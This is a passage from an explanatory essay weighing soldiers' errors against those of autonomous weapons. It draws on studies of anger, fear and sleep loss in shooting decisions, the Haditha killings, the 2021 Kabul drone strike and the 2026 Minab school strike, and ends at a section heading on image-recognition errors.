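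Warner and colleagues tried to separate some of these causes in a later sample of 421 soldiers. Soldiers with signs of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) had about four times the odds of mistreating non-combatants, but the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for combat exposure, depression, time outside the base and demographics. Combat exposure still mattered. Each additional point on a 45-point scale multiplied the odds of mistreatment by 1.07, so ten points roughly doubled them. Only 28 soldiers reported mistreating anyone, so the estimates are imprecise. The results cast doubt on the common belief that PTSD causes abuse, but they do not test Arkin's claim about rage because the model did not include anger.

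### Haditha

The killings in Haditha, Iraq, are a well-known case of troops killing civilians after losing a comrade. On 19 November 2005, a roadside bomb killed Lance Corporal Miguel Terrazas, and other Marines in his unit then killed 24 Iraqis, including women and children. They shot five men beside a car and killed the others in and around nearby houses. The Marine Corps first announced that the bomb had killed 15 of the civilians. The true account emerged after a magazine investigation in March 2006. The scandal was still in the news when troops filled in the survey that autumn and may have affected their answers.

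Investigators identified the 24 dead and established that Marines had killed them. Major General Eldon Bargewell, who examined how the Marines had reported the deaths, concluded that commanders had ignored obvious signs of serious misconduct. Prosecutors charged four enlisted men with murder and four officers with failures in reporting or investigating the killings, but no court convicted anyone of killing any of the victims. Prosecutors dropped six of the eight cases, and a court martial acquitted a seventh defendant. The squad leader, Staff Sergeant Frank Wuterich, pleaded guilty in 2012 to negligent dereliction of duty and served no time in prison.

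A court also never decided whether the motive was revenge. Wuterich said that he had been responding to a perceived threat, and admitted that he had told his men to shoot first and ask questions later. If he was telling the truth, the Marines attacked people without finding out who they were, which is reckless misidentification. If they were avenging Terrazas, they may have known that they were shooting civilians. Arkin's argument applies to both versions in different ways. A robot would feel no grief for Terrazas, and its commander could more easily risk having it identify people before it fired. But a robot without grief or fear would still have attacked the people in the houses if its commander had ordered it to treat them all as hostile.

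Haditha also shows that the official record may reveal little about motives. A later subcommittee on civilian casualty cases, quoted in Time, cited the 2006 survey as evidence that troops were reluctant to report such incidents. It suggested that troops might believe the killing was justified, fear for their careers, feel loyal to their comrades or not know that they had to report it. It also recommended a higher maximum punishment for dereliction of duty, the offence to which Wuterich had pleaded guilty.

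### Pity and cruel orders

Soldiers' emotions can also save civilians, and pity may be why Scharre's Rangers spared the young goatherd. IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* cites the writer P. W. Singer's claim that firing a missile at an eighty-year-old grandmother is no different for a robot from firing one at a T-80 tank. A soldier ordered to kill the grandmother might feel enough pity or horror to disobey.

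Some of Arkin's own evidence points the same way. He cites the American military historian S. L. A. Marshall, who reported that only 15 percent of the infantrymen in his Second World War interviews had fired at enemy positions, although 80 percent had the chance. Arkin attributes this to a lack of "offensive spirit". The men may also have been reluctant to kill, which could protect civilians as well as enemies. Historians have questioned how Marshall got his numbers, so the numbers are weak support for either explanation.

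The survey weakens the case for relying on soldiers' pity, since only about a quarter of troops said they would risk their own safety for a non-combatant. But this is an imperfect test of pity, because refusing to shoot a child usually takes less courage than running into gunfire to rescue one. A survey of misconduct also leaves out soldiers who felt an urge for revenge and restrained themselves, or who talked a friend out of it.

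Arkin answers that a robot needs only to follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, not to have all of a person's moral faculties. He thinks that in narrow situations it could do so by applying rules. His laboratory has also worked on artificial moral emotions, which *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) discusses. In one design, the robot has a numerical guilt level, which rises when an attack causes more harm than the software predicted. As the level passes set thresholds, the software disables one class of weapon after another. This could limit a series of bad attacks, but it would not save the first victim. It also depends on the robot discovering its mistake, because the boy's death would not raise the guilt level if the robot still labeled him a gunman.

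Arkin has more difficulty with the problem of cruel orders. He lists a dozen reasons why people kill civilians, including revenge, looting, punishment of a population and the belief that the killing will help win the war. He says such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence and likely to remain so. But a weapon needs no motive of its own to carry out an order from someone who has one. A government that wanted to massacre villagers would also have no reason to install Arkin's ethical limits, and could remove any already installed. He answers that people must always bear responsibility for a weapon's use. That might deter some commanders, but it would not enable the weapon to refuse an order as a soldier can. His list also includes deaths from human error and accident, but software failures can kill civilians too.

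### Ninety minutes of ethics training

Arkin's pessimism about soldiers depends on their behaviour being hard to change. At first, the Army's experience seemed to support him. After the survey came out in May 2007, General David Petraeus, the American commander in Iraq, wrote to remind his troops that their values distinguished them from the enemy (U.S. Army, *Gen. Petraeus Urges Troops to Adhere to Ethical Standards*). That autumn's survey still found unethical behaviour largely unchanged, although fewer soldiers said their units modified the rules of engagement. Soldiers were no more willing to report one another than they had been in 2006.

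Another American commander in Iraq then ordered ethics training for his whole division. Officers led sessions of 60 to 90 minutes for their immediate subordinates, who taught the next rank down, until everyone had taken part. Each group watched and discussed short clips from war films. One clip, from *Black Hawk Down*, shows soldiers trying to decide whether a child is an enemy fighter, a problem similar to that of the boy with the bat.

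Warner and colleagues studied one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. They compared 397 soldiers who had answered the 2007 survey before the training with 421 who completed a questionnaire three to four months after it. The second group came from 500 randomly chosen soldiers, of whom 84 percent agreed to take part.

| Soldiers' answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed non-combatants | 29.7% | 20.7% |
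| Damaged property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a non-combatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a non-combatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Did not know how to respond to an ethical situation | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 41.6% | 64.4% |

The fall in hitting and kicking, from 24 soldiers to 14, could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.093). The other changes in the table were statistically significant. They are also larger than they look, because the second group had seen more combat on several measures, which should have made its conduct worse.

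The study had no untrained group for comparison, so something else might have caused the improvement. Warner and colleagues considered whether soldiers behave better as a deployment goes on, but rejected this because the 2007 survey linked more time in Iraq to worse conduct. But that survey also found that conduct improved in the last four months of a deployment. Soldiers answered the second questionnaire about 10 to 12 months into a 15-month tour, so this late improvement may account for part of the change. The training could also have taught soldiers which answers their leaders wanted. The researchers think this unlikely because the questionnaire was anonymous and came months later, but soldiers who remembered the training could still have known which answers to give.

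Even with these doubts, the study makes it harder to treat the 2006 figures as a fixed limit on how well soldiers can behave. A fair comparison with robots would use well-trained, well-led soldiers, because any army with the money to develop ethical robots could also pay for a 90-minute class. The study did not measure whether the soldiers got better at telling a child from a fighter, although the class discussed it.

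### Fear and the decision to shoot

Fear affects identification more directly than anger does, and an experiment with police officers shows how. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) tested 36 officers with videos of suspects who appeared suddenly and either had a gun and fired or had no gun and surrendered. The officers had to decide at once whether to shoot. Each officer took the test both with a cannon that could fire small plastic bullets at him, which made him anxious, and with the cannon off.

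The anxious officers were more inclined to shoot, and they hit more surrendering suspects. They also reacted faster to armed suspects, but their aim was worse. Their eye movements hardly changed, so they were apparently looking in the same places. The researchers concluded that anxiety made the officers rely more on their expectation of a threat and less on what they saw. The soldiers in Kunar, after a week of daily attacks, may have made a similar mistake with the girls' sickles.

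An officer may shoot more unarmed people because he has become worse at telling them from armed people, or because he needs less evidence before he fires. The experiment mainly supports the second explanation. Requiring less evidence may help an officer survive when most suspects are armed, but it is disastrous in a street full of civilians.

This is good evidence for part of Arkin's argument, since being shot at with plastic bullets would not make a robot anxious. But people still have to decide how much evidence a robot needs before it fires. A commander who has just lost several soldiers could, out of fear, set that standard so low that the robot consistently fires at anyone holding a long object. The experiment also did not compare the officers with a machine or show how large the effect is in war, where the bullets are real, a soldier may have slept too little, and his training differs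 from a police officer's. Removing fear would not prevent errors by people who are in no danger, such as those who chose the wrong targets in Kabul in 2021 and Minab in 2026 from far behind the fighting.

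## Sleep loss: an experiment with Norwegian cadets

Defenders of autonomous weapons blame exhaustion, rage and fear for soldiers killing the wrong people. In a Norwegian experiment published in 2001, sleep-deprived military students on a field course were ordered to fire live ammunition at what they had been told were dummies. People had taken the dummies' places, and the experimenters had secretly made the weapons harmless. Fifty-nine percent of the students fired. All those who held fire said they had noticed people in the target area, but only one tried to warn the others.

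The students were young lieutenants on the Norwegian Military Academy's combat course, about a week of round-the-clock activity each June. FFI, Norway's defence research establishment, has followed the course since the early 1970s. Cadets burn 7,000 to 10,000 kilocalories a day, eat about 700 and lose roughly a tenth of their body weight, but FFI considers lack of sleep their greatest difficulty. They sleep for one to three hours. FFI's English summary gives this as a daily figure, but in the Norwegian one it could be per day or for the whole week.

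The experiment does not show that sleep loss made 59 percent of the students fire, because all of them were exhausted and there was no rested group for comparison. Some may have fired because they were ordered to. In Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, volunteers who were not short of sleep followed orders to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. Other students may have seen the figures move but refused to believe that an academy would order them to shoot people, which was a reasonable belief and in a sense a correct one. People who have gone without sleep sometimes report hallucinations, so a student might also have distrusted what he saw. The students were also firing as a group, and the sound of other rifles could have reassured anyone who had doubts.

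The error also differs from the one in Kunar, where soldiers looked at girls with sickles and came to the wrong conclusion themselves. The Norwegian students were given a false description of the target and had to notice that it was false. Most of those who noticed kept it to themselves. US Army Rangers use the word "droning" for a similar state in candidates on their course, who average under four hours of sleep a night. Droning candidates can keep walking and answer a challenge, but they struggle to grasp their situation or act on their own initiative.

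### Planning with and without sleep

In another Norwegian experiment, Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013) tested 62 naval cadets in a ship simulator, both when rested and after five days on about two and a half hours of sleep a day (*The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*). Half took the rested test first. Just before each mission, the cadets had ten minutes to write down every tactical and moral problem that might arise. Raters who did not know which cadets were rested then scored the answers.

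Rested cadets listed an average of 4.7 tactical problems and 3.0 moral problems, while tired cadets listed 3.5 and 2.0. One typical moral problem was that the crew's target data might not be good enough to tell enemies from locals, a naval version of the "boy with a baseball bat" problem. A crew that has not thought of this before the mission is less likely to ask for a second look. The average quality of the problems did not change significantly, perhaps because training had taught the cadets to spot the obvious ones automatically.

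Sleep loss also affected cadets' moral reasoning. Olsen, Pallesen and Eid, in *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, gave 71 naval and army cadets five dilemmas and found that tired cadets were much worse at reasoning from principles. *Battlefield ethics training*, however, cites a study in which sleep-deprived people took longer over moral decisions but decided no worse, though a soldier deciding whether to shoot may not have that extra time.

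*The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making*, a review, concludes that tired people have trouble dealing with the unexpected, revising plans and communicating, even when they try to compensate. Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* reports a laboratory experiment in which sleep-deprived people failed to use feedback once circumstances had changed. Both results fit the behaviour of the students on the firing range, some of whom kept firing at "dummies" that moved, while others held fire without warning anyone. Fatigue is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, though these results don't show how large a part.

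### Slow shots, missed targets and wrong targets

A tired soldier may react too slowly, fail to hit an enemy or shoot a civilian. Only the last is a false positive, and there is less evidence for it than for slow reactions.

*The effect of sleep restriction on cognitive performance in elite cognitive performers*, a systematic review, includes a study of 24 American naval aviation trainees who slept four hours a night for up to four nights. From the first night onwards, they had more lapses (reactions slower than half a second), and their slowest responses got slower.

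Sleep loss also makes people miss things they are supposed to watch for. *Fatigue and its Effect on Performance in Military Environments* (Miller, Matsangas and Shattuck, 2007) describes a nine-day field exercise in which one platoon slept three hours a night, another slept an hour and a half, and a third did not sleep. Scores on vigilance and thinking tasks fell to half their earlier level, while physical performance hardly changed. The platoon without sleep was useless as a fighting unit after 48 hours. A sentry this short of sleep is likely to overlook a gunman, which is a false negative.

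Studies disagree about whether sleep loss worsens aim. *Effects of 36 hours of sleep deprivation on military-related tasks* found no loss of shooting accuracy. It cites earlier studies that found the same in trained soldiers, and others in which conventional troops and people without military training shot worse after losing sleep. Long practice may protect a shooter's aim, but accurate aim also makes him more likely to kill a civilian he has mistaken for an enemy.

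As for choosing the wrong target, *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot* compared 20 people on restricted sleep with 20 who had slept normally. The task was to decide whether to shoot armed and unarmed targets. The analysis used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how readily they choose one answer:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

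c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The hit rate is the share of armed targets that a person shoots, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling armed from unarmed targets. A negative c means the person is biased towards shooting.

Sleep restriction had no significant effect on d′, but it lowered c from −0.025 to −0.155 (p = 0.038). If d′ were 2 in both groups, this change in c would raise the share of unarmed people shot from about 16 to 20 percent and lower the share of armed people missed from about 15 to 12 percent. The tired group would be no worse at telling a phone from a gun, but would need less evidence before firing. The anxious police officers who faced plastic bullets showed much the same change.

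Rested people demanded more evidence before shooting White targets but not before shooting Black ones. If soldiers' caution is similarly selective, rest may protect foreign civilians less than the averages suggest.

With only 40 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of discrimination, and another experiment did find one. University of Texas at Austin's *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* (2009) reports on 49 West Point cadets who quickly sorted things into categories by combining several pieces of information. They did the task twice, a day apart. The 28 who slept in between improved from 74 to 78.3 percent correct, while the accuracy of the 21 who stayed awake fell by 2.4 percent. Part of that gap may have arisen because the sleepless cadets learned less from practice, rather than because they lost skill they already had.

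Research on caffeine also suggests that faster reactions don't necessarily bring better identification. In *Caffeine improves reaction time, vigilance and logical reasoning during extended periods*, people on restricted sleep who took caffeine reacted faster and stayed more alert than those on a placebo, but they were no more accurate at choosing between friend and foe with live ammunition. The shooting tests came after the first dose each evening, so they don't show whether this was still true by the end of the night. Still, an army that gives its soldiers caffeine to keep them alert should not assume that it also makes them better at sparing civilians.

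### Training people to hold fire

Some shooters fire at civilians they could have recognised because they fail to stop themselves. Psychologists call this ability to stop "response inhibition". In *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment*, Biggs, Cain and Mitroff (2015) measured it in volunteers and then counted how many civilians each one shot in a simulation. People with poor inhibition shot more civilians, as did those who reported impulsive attention, but those with a general tendency to act hastily did not.

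Some of the volunteers then practised two inhibition tasks in three one-hour sessions, while a control group practised searching for objects in pictures. The Association for Psychological Science's *Firearm Shooting Errors Could Be Reduced Through Cognitive Training* reports that the inhibition group afterwards tended to shoot fewer civilians and the control group did not change. People with many symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) improved most. The control group makes this a stronger design than that of the study of ethics training in Iraq, although shooting a simulated civilian harms nobody.

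*The neuroscience of (not) pulling the trigger* (theGIST, 2015) reports that the participants hit more of the right targets and fewer of the wrong ones. The training therefore seems to have improved their choice of target rather than simply making them more reluctant to fire, whereas sleep loss mostly changed the cadets' readiness to shoot.

Duke Today reported in 2015 that nobody yet knew how long the benefit would last or which part of the training had produced it. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues, in *Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, note that the earlier studies used untrained people, simulated weapons or both, and they studied the question in live-fire exercises. Whether such training would help somebody in his third day without sleep is a separate question, and the one that matters for the defenders' argument about exhaustion.

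### Why laboratory rates do not transfer to combat

Even when soldiers use live weapons, their error rates on a range can be implausibly high for the field. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance*, soldiers fired at about 40 percent of the targets they should have left alone, averaged over tests with and without a tiring mental task beforehand. Fatigue made their decisions worse but not their aim. The high average was partly due to the design, in which soldiers were supposed to shoot most targets and pulling the trigger became a habit. Nearly everyone soldiers meet on a patrol through farmland is a civilian, and at the same error rate every patrol would shoot at about 40 percent of them.

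The size of an effect may not transfer either, because danger is hard to reproduce. *Performing when it matters*, a thesis on stress and military performance, tested participants in virtual combat tasks in high heat. Their heart rates changed, but their stress hormones did not, and most measures of thinking and decision-making stayed stable. Training rounds that hurt without killing add some fear to an exercise, but participants still know they will survive. Actors can add a different kind of realism. *Toward a framework of moral challenges in military operations* describes a field exercise in Canada in which trainee United Nations observers met actors playing a militia that was abusing civilians. Such observers carry no weapons, so the exercise could not measure mistaken shootings.

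Laboratory studies could understate the problem as well as exaggerate it. Olsen and colleagues suspect that in real combat, tactical and self-serving concerns would displace moral ones more than they did in the simulator. They also cite a study of officers who slept only four hours a day for several months on deployment, far longer than most experiments last. Miller and colleagues recount that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one Marine company commander went 48 hours before his first hour of sleep. Drivers in the US Army's 3rd Infantry Division fell asleep at the wheel and veered off course, and one battalion moved on without noticing that it had left an artillery battery sleeping by the road.

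The direction of the effects is probably safer to generalize than their size. It is reasonable to expect exhausted soldiers to be slower, overlook more and perhaps need less evidence before they fire. It would be a mistake to compare the 59 percent from Norway, or the 40 percent from the shooting range, with a machine's error rate.

### Machines and their tired supervisors

Sleep loss does not affect a classifier. Given the same inputs, it labels the boy the same way in the sixtieth hour of an operation as in the first, and its defenders are right to count this as an advantage. But if it mistakes his bat for a rifle, rest will not correct the error.

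In practice, the inputs to a weapon's software degrade. Dust scratches a lens or an infrared sensor drifts out of calibration, and the software still sorts the poorer images into the same few labels. A weapon may also lose its data link, and with it the latest positions of friendly troops or the order to call off an attack. Designers can make it hold fire when this happens, but it may then be useless just when an enemy is jamming the signal. If they let it continue, it acts on old information.

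People still have to clean the sensors, load the maps and watch the screens, and they get tired. Sleep loss does the most damage to vigilance tasks, such as watching an automatic weapon that rarely needs correcting. In a 48-hour field trial cited by Miller and colleagues, tasks requiring steady alertness suffered more than any others. They also note that people who are chronically short of sleep often do not feel sleepy even when they are performing much worse, so a supervisor cannot be relied on to say when he needs relief. Colleagues can often sense that someone is mentally worn out, but a supervisor who works alone with a machine has no colleagues to notice, and as of 2025 no technology could detect this as well as people can.

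An army can at least put supervisors far from the fighting and give them regular shifts, which is hard to do for an infantry platoon under fire. Night shifts are still a problem because they make people work against the body's daily rhythm. If one supervisor watches many weapons, fewer people get tired, but all of those weapons lose their human check at once if the supervisor nods off, whereas a rifleman who nods off leaves only his own post unguarded.

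## Kabul 2021 and Minab 2026: wrong targets chosen far from the fighting

People far from the fighting made two of the best-known American targeting errors of recent years. On 29 August 2021, a team in Qatar watched a car in Kabul for eight hours, misunderstood what it saw, and directed a drone strike on the car that killed an aid worker and nine other civilians. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people. A military database still listed the school as part of a base, an error that was years old.

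### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

Three days before the Kabul strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, where American forces were running an evacuation. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, described what followed at a press briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of them conflicting. A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. Other intelligence pointed to a compound where ISIS-K was supposedly planning attacks, so up to six Reaper drones watched it on the morning of 29 August. A white Corolla pulled up at 8:52, and the Americans followed it for the rest of the day.

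| Time | What happened | How the Americans read it |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 am | The Corolla stops at the suspected compound and two men collect a bag | A link to the plotters, especially as the airport bomber had used a computer bag |
| 11:19 am | Three men unload bags and jugs at another compound | A match for a new intelligence report that an ISIS-K cell leader was dropping off supplies |
| 2:00–3:47 pm | Men load containers into the boot | Explosives |
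| 4:51 pm | The car backs into a courtyard 3 km from the airport, the closest it has come all day | A possible attack within moments |
| 4:51–4:53 pm | A man walks up to the car | A co-conspirator |
| 4:53 pm | A Hellfire missile hits the car and causes an unexpectedly large fireball | Proof of explosives in the car |

The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was 43 and worked for Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation based in California. Its office was in the compound where the men unloaded the jugs. NationofChange's *Pentagon doc reveals US lied about Afghan civilians killed* (2023) reports that the supposed explosives were water containers, and according to Airwars, Ahmadi usually collected water for aid distribution during his working day. Analysts had inferred explosives from the size of the load and its "careful handling", a phrase Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives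 lost in botched US drone strike* quotes from the military's file. People are also likely to handle full water containers carefully.

McKenzie's timeline also includes events for which he gave no sinister explanation. The Corolla spent more than an hour at an office building around lunchtime, and late in the afternoon it dropped off three passengers in different places. This looks like a man giving his colleagues a lift home, but it apparently did little to weaken the team's belief that the driver was preparing an attack.

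How far an observation should change a belief depends on how much likelier it is if the belief is true than if it is false:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the act if he is a bomber ÷ probability of the act if he is not)

If the team began with a 1 percent chance that the driver was a bomber, then saw five acts that it considered each three times likelier from a bomber than from anyone else, its estimate would rise to 71 percent. If an aid worker was just as likely as a bomber to do each of those things, the estimate should still be 1 percent after eight hours. Confirmation bias makes people use the wrong ratio, so watching longer only makes them more certain. The calculation also multiplies the five ratios, which is valid only if each act is independent evidence. In Kabul, the containers looked like explosives partly because of where the car had been that morning.

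To protect bystanders, the team waited until the car had parked and set the missile to explode inside it. But there were children in the courtyard where it parked. The team reported only two adult men, one in the car and one beside it. A later review of the video found a child in the compound two minutes before the launch. "They 100% did not pick up on the child," the Air Force's Inspector General, Lieutenant General Sami Said, told reporters, according to CBS News. He also thought analysts could easily have missed the child in real time, The Washington Times (2021) reports. Trees and a roof overhang blocked part of the drones' view.

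The Center for Civilians in Conflict lists the dead as Ahmadi; his children Zamir (20), Faisal (16) and Farzad (10); his cousin Naser (30); and five younger children, Arwin (7), Benyamin (6), Malika (3), Somaya (3) and Hayat (2).

Investigators later concluded that the fireball, which had seemed to confirm the theory, most likely came from a propane tank behind the car. Some of those involved learned within about 20 minutes that they might have killed civilians, and within three hours analysts believed that three children were dead, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. But on 1 September General Mark Milley, the most senior US officer, was still calling the strike "righteous". McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, a week after the New York Times identified Ahmadi.

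### What the Inspector General found

Said interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part directly. He found no violation of law and called the strike an honest mistake. He attributed the error to "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" (Axios, *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike*, 2021).

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Said thought the team's interest in the Corolla was reasonable. In his view, the intelligence was probably sound, but the team wrongly connected it with that house and car. CNA's analysts would call this misassociation. McKenzie still believed that ISIS-K had used the compound, because rockets were fired from it towards the airport the next day. If he was right, the Americans were watching the correct building but followed an innocent visitor away from it.

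The communication problem resembled the one in Uruzgan in 2010, when analysts who had seen children could not speak to the ground team directly. In 2021, the teams supporting the drones could send extra context to the people in Qatar only through a secure chat. Said recommended better information sharing, a better way to check for civilians, and a procedure to counter confirmation bias. One such procedure might assign an analyst to argue that the driver is innocent.

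Said's full report is still classified. The Pentagon released only a one-page fact sheet, according to Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report*, so outsiders cannot check how he separated bias from bad luck. Anyone reviewing a video after a disaster also knows what to look for. Said repeatedly warned against drawing conclusions about other strikes from this "very unique" one, but Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argues that his account raises doubts about the methods behind the whole drone programme.

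An older case supports those doubts. Airwars describes a strike in May 2017, during the war against ISIS, that American forces launched because a vehicle was moving fast. Officials who reviewed the video soon identified the two people killed as children. Observers treated fast driving as suspicious in 2017 and slow loading of a car as suspicious in 2021, which suggests that they can see a threat in almost any behaviour once they expect one.

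McKenzie stressed that this "was not a rushed strike", but he also spoke of "extreme time pressure" and said there had been no time to study the driver's normal routine. These descriptions can both be accurate, because eight hours is a long time to watch a car but too short to learn that its driver collects water every day.

Said's summary of the causes does not include rage or exhaustion. Fear may still have contributed. Everyone involved knew about the 13 deaths at the airport, and McKenzie's account suggests that commanders there, who were in danger themselves, took part in the assessment. But the people in Qatar were not under fire, and a calm, rested team with the same reports and obstructed view could have made the same chain of inferences.

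### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. That day two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and its grounds during classes.

Early death tolls varied. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike* gave 165 in March, while NDTV's *US Missile Struck Iran School Due To 'Targeting Error' Using Outdated Data* gave more than 175. Iranian officials settled on 168, a figure some United Nations statements also used, according to Tehran Times' *UN special rapporteur describes Minab school attack as war crime*. The latest and most detailed count, published in November in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 members of staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. The article does not say who compiled the figures. Early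 reports described the victims as almost all girls, but by this count 73 of the dead pupils were boys and 47 were girls.

The American government has not publicly accepted responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the explosion to an American attack in a May address to the House of Representatives. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to consider it a war crime. The Pentagon began its own investigation in March. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that officials intended to delay the findings until after the elections, and the findings were still unpublished by late November. Most of what is known about the causes therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously and may have reasons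 to blame another office or a supplier.

The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Officers at Central Command produced the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the building as part of the base, according to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. The data had been wrong for almost a decade. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times, describes commercial satellite images in which the school's separate walls and entrances appear complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

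At least one American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system with no connection to the military's main targeting database, and nobody corrected the main entry. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* relays a New York Times finding that the targeting staff used satellite images about seven years old in which the school did not appear. But images from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the playground, so either the images were older than reported or the staff failed to recognise what was in them.

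### Who checked the target

A target normally passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews in turn. This is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because a lawyer who receives a file marked "Revolutionary Guard facility" has little reason to object unless someone questions the label. The reviewers' errors are then correlated, like those of the Rangers in Khowst who all took their comrades for the enemy.

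The reviewers also had little time. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials told Bloomberg that the order for such a large attack had left less time to finalise the target list. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but before this war they were already doing much of that work in minutes with the Maven Smart System, software by the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources.

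Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have asked what the building was now used for. The Biden administration had built up teams of these specialists after the Kabul strike, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of the teams, cutting staff across several by about 90 percent. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have exposed the mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that relying on outdated intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. The United Nations mission concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

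In the Minab case, commanders were in a hurry because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Iran could respond, and they had chosen when to attack. Public accounts do not mention grief for a comrade, panic or three nights without sleep.

### What is known about AI in Minab

In *Is AI already killing people by accident?*, published the day after the strike, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discussed whether AI had caused it. He said that current systems were unreliable, but wrote that he had "no idea what happened". His suspicion was reasonable given how heavily the military used AI, but he had no evidence about this particular target.

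The first official findings leaked on 11 March and concerned the old data. A Washington Post report in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a probable intelligence error on the target list. By April, Anna Hehir (2026) wrote in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that most of the blame had fallen on human error, although she opposes such uses of AI.

Software had a larger role in later accounts. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg for its September investigation listed over-reliance on AI among several causes. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

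The officials complained about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. They did not claim that an algorithm had misidentified the school as a base. Staff entered the site into Maven with its old military label, and it later appeared among the recommended targets for the first day. How much the software contributed to that recommendation is not publicly known.

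The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (July 2026) relays CNN's report that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry alerts telling staff to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings for "expediency". Perhaps the alerts appeared in a different program from Maven, or the people who ignored them were not those who expected Maven to help. If the software gave no warning, engineers can add one, but if officials dismissed the warnings, the remedy is to change the schedule.

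### What software could have caught

In Kabul, a program that counted people in the video might have detected more than the two adults the team reported. A third person of any age should have prompted another look, so the program would not have needed to recognise a child. But it would have been limited to the same view through the trees, and someone would have had to read its alert and stop the strike within two minutes. A map of aid organisations' offices could have helped much sooner if it had included Ahmadi's, because the Corolla reached that office at 9:35 in the morning, more than seven hours before the strike.

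Software could have made other errors that the analysts made. A program set to look for a white Corolla at the suspected compound would have picked out Ahmadi's car, which fitted the description. Camera footage also can't show whether a closed container holds water or explosives. Software trained to treat containers from a suspected bomber's car as dangerous would have classified these as dangerous, as the analysts did.

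The error at Minab would have been easier for a machine to catch. Comparing the database entry with a current map, or with commercial images showing a playground, would probably have revealed the discrepancy, and checking the entry's age doesn't require AI. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that search for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies, but there is no public test of how many they miss or how often they raise false alarms.

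False alarms matter because people have to spend time clearing them. Suppose a third of 1,000 targets carried a warning about old data, and an analyst needed an hour to clear each warning. The checks would take more than 300 hours of work, and a commander determined to attack on Saturday would be tempted to skip them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted whether human approval was enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. Designers could instead make the software block a target until someone confirms what the building is now, but commanders would have to accept a slower attack.

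Without such a check, a fully autonomous weapon sent to the same coordinates could also have hit the school. Better aim and calmer operators would not have helped, since the Tomahawks apparently struck the building that had been chosen as the target.

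## A turtle labelled a rifle: how image recognition goes wrong

The error in Minab was in a database. A weapon that finds the boy with the bat by itself relies on a classifier to recognise him from a picture. Researchers have deliberately caused a classifier to label a turtle a rifle. Notorious mistakes like this seem to confirm the critics' claim that machines err in ways no human would, but on pictures that nobody has altered to fool a machine, the errors of people and machines partly overlap. In one recent test, a few models failed on much the same pictures as people did, though most models still did not.

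### From pixels to a label

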